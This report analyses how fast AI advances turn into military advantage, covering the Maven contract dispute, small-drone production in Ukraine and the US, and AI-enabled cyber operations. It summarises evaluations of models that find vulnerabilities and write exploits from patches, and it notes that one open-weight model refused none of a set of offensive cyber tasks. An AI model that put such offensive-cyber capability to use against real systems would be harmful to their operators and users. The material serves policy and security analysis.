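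The appeals judges disagreed about how much control a supplier should have. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

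The majority's reasoning implies that the faster the Pentagon takes each new model under the 30-day rule, the more often its suppliers can change the behaviour of software that its forces rely on. Having eight suppliers reduces this risk, and officials say the military never lost access to the most advanced AI. But from March to August the timetable for one of its most important models depended on contract terms, a war and several lawsuits, while the technical work of connecting a replacement was comparatively easy.

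### What practitioners think holds the military back

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives a broader view. They work mostly at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and at the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and 111 responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years.

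The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI well beyond human level was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never be developed. These forecasts predate the evidence from METR that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier in November, so the same respondents might give earlier dates now.

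The team also asked what would help or hinder the armed forces in adopting AI. Respondents most often mentioned people, especially the shortage of staff who understand what AI can and cannot do. Many named data as the main technical obstacle, because the armed forces keep it in systems that cannot share it and secrecy rules limit who may combine it. Slow purchasing came up in about a quarter of the answers on obstacles. Other respondents blamed a culture that punishes failed programmes so severely that nobody wants to experiment. One respondent predicted that the military with "the highest learning rate" would win even with slightly worse AI.

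Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the main constraints on the military are human and institutional, not technological. This fits Maven's history, but the evidence is fairly weak. It comes from optional written answers, which the team sorted with help from language models, and respondents did not have to weigh institutions against technology directly. The sample probably overrepresents people who already care about AI policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the project. Some respondents also cited a technical constraint, describing current models as too unreliable for security work.

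When the team asked practitioners about the risks of military AI, 62% put decisions moving too quickly for human commanders among their top three. An armed force that removed every obstacle to adoption could then find that its officers no longer understood the operations they were supposed to direct.

### A competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that countries compete in AI through data, computing power, skilled people and the institutions that turn these into something useful. On this view, rival armed forces will have access to broadly similar AI, and the advantage will go to whichever learns to use it best. Horowitz and Ding similarly argue that a technology's invention matters less than its spread.

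The Maven case mostly supports Scharre's argument. In 2026, the United States gained more from having a working platform than it would have from a model three months newer. Grossman and Goldman similarly argue that a force needs a good enough model, a deep understanding of its data and a way to put the results to use. But a rival with an equivalent platform could install the best open-weight model within days, so the AI lead (L) would be its main source of delay.

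A country without such a platform could have the best model in the world and still struggle to use it in a war. China appears to understand this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study of Chinese military purchasing documents that found sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. They also cite a press investigation into a proposal for Russia to give China combat data from Ukraine in return for AI capacity. Such data would help with the problem that slowed Maven, although Russian data about Ukrainian tanks would be less useful for finding American ships.

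Sarma and colleagues raised the possibility that AI could speed up its own adoption, which would weaken Scharre's argument. A country might then build a platform like Maven in months. But the AI would still need approval for use on classified networks, and the Anthropic dispute shows that people can argue about such approval for a long time.

### Faster software, the same weapons

If better AI doubled the speed of targeting while the numbers of ships, missiles and crews stayed the same, the effect on a battle would depend on what had been limiting the force.

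In Iran, a shortage of targets was probably not the main limit on American strikes for long. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. At the highest rate in Manson's book, Maven could have produced a list of 13,000 in under three days. Some targets appear only later, and commanders may reject many suggestions, but a gap this large suggests that aircraft, weapons and commanders' choices usually limited the pace of strikes, and that faster software would have added little.

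Faster targeting can matter a great deal against targets that move. For example, a missile launcher might stay in one place for 40 minutes, and an American missile might take 20 minutes to reach it. If analysts and commanders need an hour to find the launcher and approve the attack, the missile arrives 40 minutes too late. If software cuts that hour to ten minutes, the missile arrives with ten minutes to spare. Cutting the ten minutes to one would gain nothing more, because the missile already arrives in time. And if the launcher's crew learns to move every 15 minutes, software can't help until the missile starts closer or flies faster.

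Better information has sometimes made existing equipment more effective. Grossman and Goldman describe a simple geometric rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to direct fighters towards German bombers. It raised the share of successful interceptions to about 90% when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude, with no change to the aircraft. In Iraq in 2007, the National Security Agency began processing intercepted communications, images and captured material together, close to the fighting. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach soldiers then arrived in hours or minutes.

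Faster targeting can also use up weapons sooner. A force with 4,000 missiles that fires 100 a day can keep firing for 40 days. If AI helps it find enough good targets to fire 300 a day, the stock lasts less than two weeks. Firing faster is worthwhile if the early strikes cripple the enemy, but dangerous if the war goes on. In 2001 the Pentagon feared running out of JDAMs in Afghanistan, even though its targeting was much slower than it is now.

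Stanley raised the same problem after the Iran campaign. He said the Pentagon had often underestimated how long wars would last, and he doubted that its supply chains could sustain 13,000 strikes every 38 days for months or years. He now wants to use AI to connect battlefield data with logistics and purchasing, so that officials can see what to order today for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. This could reveal shortages earlier and reduce waste, but factories would still have to make the missiles.

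## Small drones in Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine and the United States both buy small attack drones that fly into a target and explode. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles showing the drone's camera feed. Both countries know how to make them, so the difference in numbers comes almost entirely from the conversion lag. Ukraine will probably make more than eight million this year. After its first big competition for such drones, in early 2026, the Pentagon took five and a half months to receive 13,440, which is less than Ukraine makes in a day.

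### From a few thousand drones to millions

Ukraine had a very small drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. Volunteers built many of the first FPV drones in flats and garages from parts meant for racing hobbyists, and charities paid for them. At the end of 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky first promised a million drones a year, and many people did not believe him. By July 2026 he was claiming that Ukraine produced ten million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

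| Year | Ukrainian drone output (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A few thousand |
| 2023 | 300,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones, or 10 million drones of all kinds |

Most of these figures are officials' round numbers, and they do not all cover the same kinds of drone. The 2025 figure is the least certain. Warrior Maven, a military news site, reports that Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, gave 4.5 million as Ukraine's total so far, but he probably meant the previous year alone. Estimates for 2026 have kept rising. West expected six million, and in July his colleague Travis Metz expected six to seven million, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026). On 27 November, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine made 8–9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) gave the higher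 figure in the table.

Ukraine's government helped small workshops by making it easy to get paid. It cut taxes on imported parts, let drone makers keep profits of up to 25% on state contracts, and in 2023 set up an agency called Brave1 that gives grants to inventors. It also gave brigades money to buy drones themselves. Units can now earn points for hits recorded on video and exchange the points for drones in an online shop, so a workshop whose drones work well can get more orders within weeks.

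Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the defence ministry's purchasing agency has ordered 5.5 times as many drones this year as it had a year earlier, and that deliveries have grown almost 3.7-fold. Some workshops have become large companies. One, SkyFall, makes 123,000 drones a month, a British partner told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). Drones now account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

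Ukraine could expand drone production this fast partly because it did not have to build the whole industry. Its workshops, like Russia's, buy cheap motors, batteries, cameras and electronics from China, where factories already made them for civilian drones. An FPV drone costs Ukraine about $500 to $1,000. Ukraine is trying to make more of the parts itself.

### Jamming and the answers to it

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the camera's picture. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses control or sees only static. Early in the war, pilots responded by switching to other frequencies, and jammer crews then jammed more frequencies. Each change needed only a different radio or new software, and the two sides could complete a cycle in weeks or a few months.

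In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. The cable carries the commands and the video, so jammers can't block them. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using these drones in large numbers as well. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but it works well enough that the Shrike 10, which won the Pentagon's first drone competition, can also be flown by cable.

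Another answer to jamming is to let software fly the last part of the attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and an image-recognition model on the drone tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Jammers near the target are then much less effective, because the drone no longer needs a link to the pilot. The American company Neros offers this on its Archer AI drone, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. The model has to be small enough to run on a cheap chip, so having slightly better frontier AI gives a country little advantage here. The model can also lose the target in smoke or follow a decoy.

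Defenders can still stop drones that no longer need a radio by hanging nets over roads, firing shotguns and sending up interceptor drones. Infantry have also changed their tactics. RBC-Ukraine reports that the large number of drones has ended the Russian practice of attacking in groups of 30 to 50 people.

The response lag (R) in this war is therefore short, and a new drone's advantage soon wears off. Suppose the enemy always needs three months to find a countermeasure, and a force needs six months to field each improvement. Even if engineers start on the next improvement as soon as they deliver the last one, the force will spend half its time with drones that the enemy can already stop. The number of drones matters, but so does how often a factory can change what it makes.

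### Twelve years for an ordinary weapon

The usual American system for buying weapons is much slower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Major programmes, 75 of the 104, now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects the average to rise because several late programmes have yet to set new delivery dates.

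The Pentagon also has a faster acquisition route, which is supposed to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, so engineers were still inventing parts of the weapons when they were supposed to be finishing them. GAO found that some of these programmes end without producing anything the armed forces can use.

These figures can't fairly be compared directly with Ukraine's, because the programmes include nuclear submarines and an aircraft carrier, which no workshop could build in a few months. But if an AI breakthrough required a new warship or aircraft, that vessel or plane would normally have to go through this system, and most of the 12 years would still be ahead.

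### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme meant to avoid the usual delays and field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The drones were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. By January 2025, as the government changed, the programme's future was already uncertain (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*).

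Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025 without a public announcement that the program had met its target. Press reports suggested that it had delivered hundreds of drones. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, later noted that the Pentagon had released no recent updates.

The second phase of Replicator, for defence against small drones, shows how the budget can delay even an urgent programme. The Pentagon announced it in September 2024 but planned to request the money in its 2026 budget, according to *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024). That financial year began in October 2025.

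### The Drone Dominance Program

The next attempt started with better funding and a simpler product. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to build up the American drone industry, and in July Hegseth told the armed forces to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of September 2026. The Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program in December with a budget of about $1.1 billion.

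The programme holds a series of competitions, called Gauntlets, and buys from the companies whose drones do best. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) set out the original plan. Twelve companies would make 30,000 drones in the first round at $5,000 per drone. In the last round, five companies would make 150,000 at $2,300 per drone. West and Metz (2026) told the Senate in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* that, as of February 2026, the aim was more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

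Soldiers tested drones from 25 companies at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March. The winners' contracts required them to deliver half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In June, the Drone Dominance programme's website showed orders for 20,000 drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Companies had shipped 2,960 of them and the military had accepted 1,040. That same month, the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, put the total ordered at 30,000 in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

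By 25 August the website showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered, or 60%. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that only three of the eleven companies had completed their orders. Most of the others had delivered about half. The website showed no deliveries from Perennial Autonomy, which probably understates what the company can do, because it had already supplied many drones directly to military units under other contracts.

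The drones improved quickly. In the first round, only 24% reached 10 kilometres. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 models in the second round's long-distance test, in August, reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. By October it had ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

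Metz said in July that total orders would reach just under 200,000 by February 2027. That now looks optimistic, because the first two rounds come to about 82,000 and the third will not start until spring.

In November the Pentagon announced that another of its offices had sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to the Middle East during 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of these were for stopping enemy drones and only about 1,300 were flying attack drones, which are larger, long-range weapons. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), so it would take less than five days to make 1,300.

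The Pentagon said these cheap systems turn the *cost-exchange ratio* in America's favour. The ratio is what one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone, for example, spends $20 for every dollar the attacker spends. Cheap interceptors improve the ratio, but only if Congress pays for enough of them. In September the Pentagon announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars, but it had committed only $50 million, less than 1% of the total. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* that the rest depended on the next budget.

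### Where the time went

| Step | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, money and requirements | Trump's order in June 2025 to the programme's launch in December | 6 months |
| Competition and contracts | December 2025 to early March 2026 | 3 months |
| Parts and assembly | March to 25 August 2026 | More than 5 months, for 60% of the order |
| Acceptance | From June 2026 | Overlaps with delivery |
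| First training for a pilot in the trials | | 2 hours |

It took less than 15 months to get from a presidential order to more than 13,000 drones, which is very fast for the Pentagon.

The requirements stage was short because officials did not try to describe the perfect drone in advance. They explained on the programme's website that they were buying drones based on performance in trials, not "paper requirements". DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) adds that soldiers' opinions counted towards the scores, so a powerful drone could lose to one that was easier to fly. Congress had also provided the money in advance; otherwise the programme might have had to wait for a budget, as Replicator's second phase did.

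The contracts also came quickly. The Pentagon named the 25 competitors on 3 February, began the trials on 18 February and published the results in early March. But an expert from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, told the Financial Times in July that a lack of large orders was hampering Western drone makers' attempts to increase production, according to RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026).

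A shortage of parts seems to have caused most of the delay. American law bars the military from using important Chinese drone components, and suppliers outside China do not make enough. Inside Unmanned Systems lists shortages of sensors, motors, batteries, chips, navigation systems and the circuits that control motor speed. West and Metz had warned the Senate in February that the orders might strain suppliers. They also planned to exclude drones with motors or batteries from China and certain other countries, starting with the second round. In July the Pentagon tightened its rules on American parts again.

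The shortage was partly deliberate, because officials wanted large orders to show investors that making parts could be profitable. Some new factories have followed. The army opened its own motor production line in Pennsylvania on 30 June (Defense Contract Management Agency, 2026). In August the Pentagon offered the company PDW $820 million in conditional backing to make parts in Alabama, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. These factories won't help with the first order, but Metz is probably right that getting from zero to 200,000 drones is harder than expanding after that, because later expansion can start with existing suppliers.

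Assembling the drones was easier. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that Neros was making 2,500 drones a month at its old plant, more than its initial order of 2,400. Its new plant is supposed to produce 100,000 by the end of 2026.

Some finished drones then waited for inspection. As of August, the military had not formally accepted any drones from three of the companies, including Skycutter, the British winner of the first round. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components, or that the paperwork was slow.

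Pilots needed two hours of training to take part in the trials, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Units still need much longer to learn how to find targets for drones, supply them in battle and protect their pilots. Each attack drone flies only once, so training with live ones uses up part of the stock.

AI could have shortened some of these steps. It can help write radio software, redesign a drone around parts that are in stock, or check inspection records. SkyFall and Skycutter redesigned their drone without Chinese parts to qualify for the American competition. But a redesign only helps if someone makes enough of the replacement motors.

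### A cruise missile in 16 weeks

One American missile has become a popular example of AI speeding up weapons development. In The Daily Signal's *AI Isn't the Future of Our National Security. It's the Present*, Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other former officials write that AI took the missile from concept to a flight-tested weapon in 16 weeks. They conclude that forces now field weapons "in weeks rather than years".

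The claim comes from a 24 April 2025 press release by Divergent (2025), a company that uses AI design software, 3D printing and robots to make vehicle structures. Divergent made the body, wings and fins of a small cruise missile called RAACM for another company, CoAspire. It delivered the first parts by week 10. Complete missiles entered ground tests by week 14, and one flew in week 16.

This is impressive engineering, but it was only one part of the project. CoAspire already had a design when Divergent began adapting it for factory production. Navy SBIR (2024), a publication on the navy's support for small companies, shows that RAACM was under an air force contract in 2024. Trimble, in *Fresh Approach Ushers In New Era For Mass-Produced Cruise Missiles*, traces the idea back about three years, to CoAspire's decision to make a missile costing roughly $300,000. In April 2026, a year after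 Divergent's announcement, CoAspire said that RAACM was in production for an American government customer, according to Defense Daily's *CoAspire Unveils Extended Range Affordable Cruise Missile* (2026).

A missile also needs an engine, a guidance system and a warhead. CoAspire gets its parts from suppliers in 26 American states and two European countries, and printing the body faster does not give those suppliers more machines or workers.

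The air force's timetable for similar missiles is a better guide to how long production takes. Its ERAM programme, which began as a way to give Ukrainian aircraft cheap cruise missiles, went from concept to the start of prototype production in 14 months. Militarnyi's *US Seeks Manufacturers for Over 1,000 ERAM Missiles Developed for Ukraine* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the air force asked companies about making more than 1,000 further missiles within 15 months of signing a contract. *USAF Widens Lower-Cost Cruise Missile Effort To Also Include Glide Bombs* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that this is a new round of the programme, which now also covers bombs without engines. Even if AI cut the design time from 16 weeks to a day, making the missiles could still take up to 15 months.

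Faster design is more useful when an enemy keeps finding countermeasures. A company that can change a missile's shape in weeks can fit a new sensor or a different engine without stopping for a year, but only if it already has a working production line.

### China's hold on drone parts

China has captured almost 90% of the global drone market, according to Senate figures reported by Warrior Maven. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, blames subsidies and prices set low enough to drive out competitors. China already has the motor, battery and camera factories that the United States is now trying to build.

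This probably gives China a much shorter conversion lag for small drones. Suppose an American company develops AI that makes drones far better at finding targets, and a Chinese company matches it three months later. If the United States needs 24 months to field the new drones in large numbers and China needs nine, then L + C2 − C1 is 3 + 9 − 24, or minus 12 months. China would field its drones a year earlier despite starting with worse AI. To have any advantage window, the United States would have to cut its lag below 12 months.

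The Chinese armed forces would still have to choose a design, test it, pay for it and train soldiers, and they have no recent experience of a large war. Outsiders know little about how many attack drones China has. The nine months are only an illustration, but parts would probably delay China less than they have delayed the United States.

Small drones might not matter equally in every war. A drone with a range of 15 kilometres is very useful in trench warfare but cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. However, many of the companies that supply parts for small drones could also make motors, batteries and electronics for longer-range drones and robot boats.

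China can also lengthen other countries' conversion lags by refusing to sell to them. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to its customers. Daniel Driscoll, the US army secretary, wants a domestic supply chain that the army could expand quickly in a war, and expects to have one within a year or two. Until then, American companies that still use Chinese parts could lose access to them just when the army needed the most drones. Ukraine has been able to keep buying Chinese parts throughout its war because it is not fighting China.

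## Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, the attacker uses software to break into other people's computers, then steals information or stops the machines working. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the attacker doesn't need to manufacture hardware such as motors or batteries. If a better AI model can give a country a military advantage within months, it is most likely to do so in cyber operations.

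Attackers rely on vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let outsiders do things its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method of using one. Finding serious vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take rare specialists a lot of time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can do much of this work on its own.

### What Mythos could do

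Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

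The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

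The simulated company had no security staff, and AISI had already given the model access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

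Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the American government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good". Mythos does seem to have improved on earlier models, given AISI's results. But AISI saw a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April, so Anthropic's lead over other American companies may have been very short.

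### Who could use it

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. This was meant to let them fix their vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

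The National Security Agency (NSA) also had access to Mythos, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In one exercise with American intelligence agencies, the model found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, an official told the Associated Press. The official said that finding the vulnerabilities so quickly did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, also reports a stronger claim by Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official's account is more precise and probably safer to rely on.

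The NSA also uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, which officials describe as an "experimental" use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Anthropic placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations, and no public evidence shows that Mythos has contributed to a successful attack on a foreign state.

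Less than ten weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos and Warner's remarks about the test, which is very fast by military standards. But in late April only some government agencies had the model. In June the White House ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newer Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA lost access too (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, is trying to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that it was building systems that could run any model, even an open-source Chinese one.

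### How long the lead lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Open-weight models again give a rough measure of China's progress.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that open-weight models might take longer to repeat the big jump of April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

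Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, four months after Mythos Preview. On a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5, a public and more limited version of Mythos 5. It did less well at writing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically on cyber tasks and considered the model dangerous enough to delay releasing its weights by two weeks.

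On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This estimate combines several tests, so it is probably a better guide than any one score. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the AI lead (L) in cyber operations, although the lead could be four months on some tasks, and longer if the NSA sees new models before the public does.

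Anthropic can restrict who uses Mythos, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that limiting access to Mythos no longer achieves much. That conclusion is too strong if restricting access for a few months gives defenders enough time to fix their most important software.

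A country can also renew its lead, because each stronger model may find vulnerabilities that the previous one missed. Anthropic, for example, had released Mythos 5.1 by October. A country whose models stay six months ahead of its rival's could keep finding new ways into the rival's systems, as long as the software still contains enough serious mistakes.

### What still takes time

A vulnerability is useful only if the target runs the faulty software and the attacker can reach it. The most valuable military networks are often separate from the internet, and getting into them may require help from a spy or a supplier, or years of work. China has got into American communications, water and power networks. In 2024 American agencies said Chinese hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. A new AI model does not immediately give the United States equivalent access to Chinese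 networks.

Attackers then have to learn how the target works. Suppose planners want to stop ammunition trains for two days. They need to know which computers dispatch the trains, whether the staff could run the railway by telephone, and how soon engineers could restore the system from backups. They also need some assurance that the attack won't spread to hospitals or to an ally's railway. AI could speed up much of this by reading stolen manuals and mapping the network, but railway workers know some things that aren't written down.

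Before AI, a cyberattack could take months to prepare. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine after spending at least six months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand.

Commanders also need authority to attack. An attack can reveal access that intelligence agencies use for spying, so somebody has to decide whether a few hours of disruption are worth losing that access. In 2018 the American military gained authority to conduct cyber operations as an ordinary military activity. In 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said that demand for these operations "far exceeds the supply we have". Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports that expanding the supply is Sutton's single priority.

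Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations in the 2027 financial year, up from $5 million for 2026, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes the army cyber command's plan for a complete defensive team of AI agents. If such teams work, they could quickly relieve the shortage of skilled people, though their commanders would still have to choose targets and accept the risks.

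### The defender's clock

Defenders can remove a software vulnerability by writing a correction, called a patch, and installing it on every affected machine. AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster than writing or installing patches.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) gives detailed figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up.

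Schneier found it odd that developers had patched so few vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already answered some of this criticism by pointing out that developers customarily get 90 days before a vulnerability becomes public, and that most of that time remained. It also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Companies fixing their own code were faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 in a single release while testing Mythos.

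Users then have to install the patch. A browser can update itself overnight, but a power company may have to test a patch on old equipment and wait for a planned shutdown. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to locate the vulnerability. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows.

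Hurried patching is also risky, because a faulty patch can stop a system as effectively as an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Organisations that install patches faster have less time to catch such mistakes, and they now have more patches to check. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

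National security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. Mozilla is more hopeful in *The zero-days are numbered*. It writes that security had until now been largely a draw between attackers and defenders, but that its own team is past the worst and defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". This is plausible for a browser with a full-time security team and automatic updates, but less so for a water company with 20-year-old controllers and one technician.

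Patching also works against American offensive operations. People all over the world use Windows, Linux and the main browsers, so a patch that protects an American bank also protects a Chinese ministry that installs it. The NSA can keep a vulnerability secret for its own use, but then American networks stay exposed to it.

### A short window

For cyber operations, the response lag R in the window formula (the smaller of L + C2 − C1 and R) is mainly the time the rival needs to patch or isolate its systems. The figures below are illustrative, are given in months, and assume a six-month AI lead.

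| Situation | C1 | C2 | R | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides already have access, and the rival patches in three months | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides already have access, but the rival's old equipment takes two years to patch | 1 | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| The leader must first get in, while the rival already has access | 9 | 3 | 24 | None |

The first two cases support the claim that AI can bring a military advantage within months, because the leader can act almost immediately, though it has to use the advantage before it disappears. In the third case, the leader spends its whole AI lead getting into position, so years of earlier spying could be more useful than a better model.

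### A disabling first strike

A window of three to six months would be long enough if a single attack could settle the conflict. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that this might become possible. He described a "splendid first cyber strike" so effective that the victim could not retaliate with one of its own. He asked senators to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones.

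Such a workforce could attack thousands of networks at once while defenders repaired them at human speed. The Mythos results make this more plausible than it was in March 2025. But Mitre presented it as a possibility, and said in the same testimony that military history suggests adopting a technology matters more than achieving it first.

The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. Suppose it has to disable 50 systems to prevent retaliation, and each attack has an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that all 50 work is about 8%. To have a 90% chance overall, the attacker would need each attack to work 99.8% of the time. It could not rehearse against the real systems without risking discovery, so it would have trouble knowing whether it had reached that level.

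AI could improve the odds by finding several ways into each system. With three independent methods per system, each working 80% of the time, the chance of disabling all 50 systems rises sharply to about 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of retaliation. The methods may not be independent, however, since a single software update or alert administrator could block all three.

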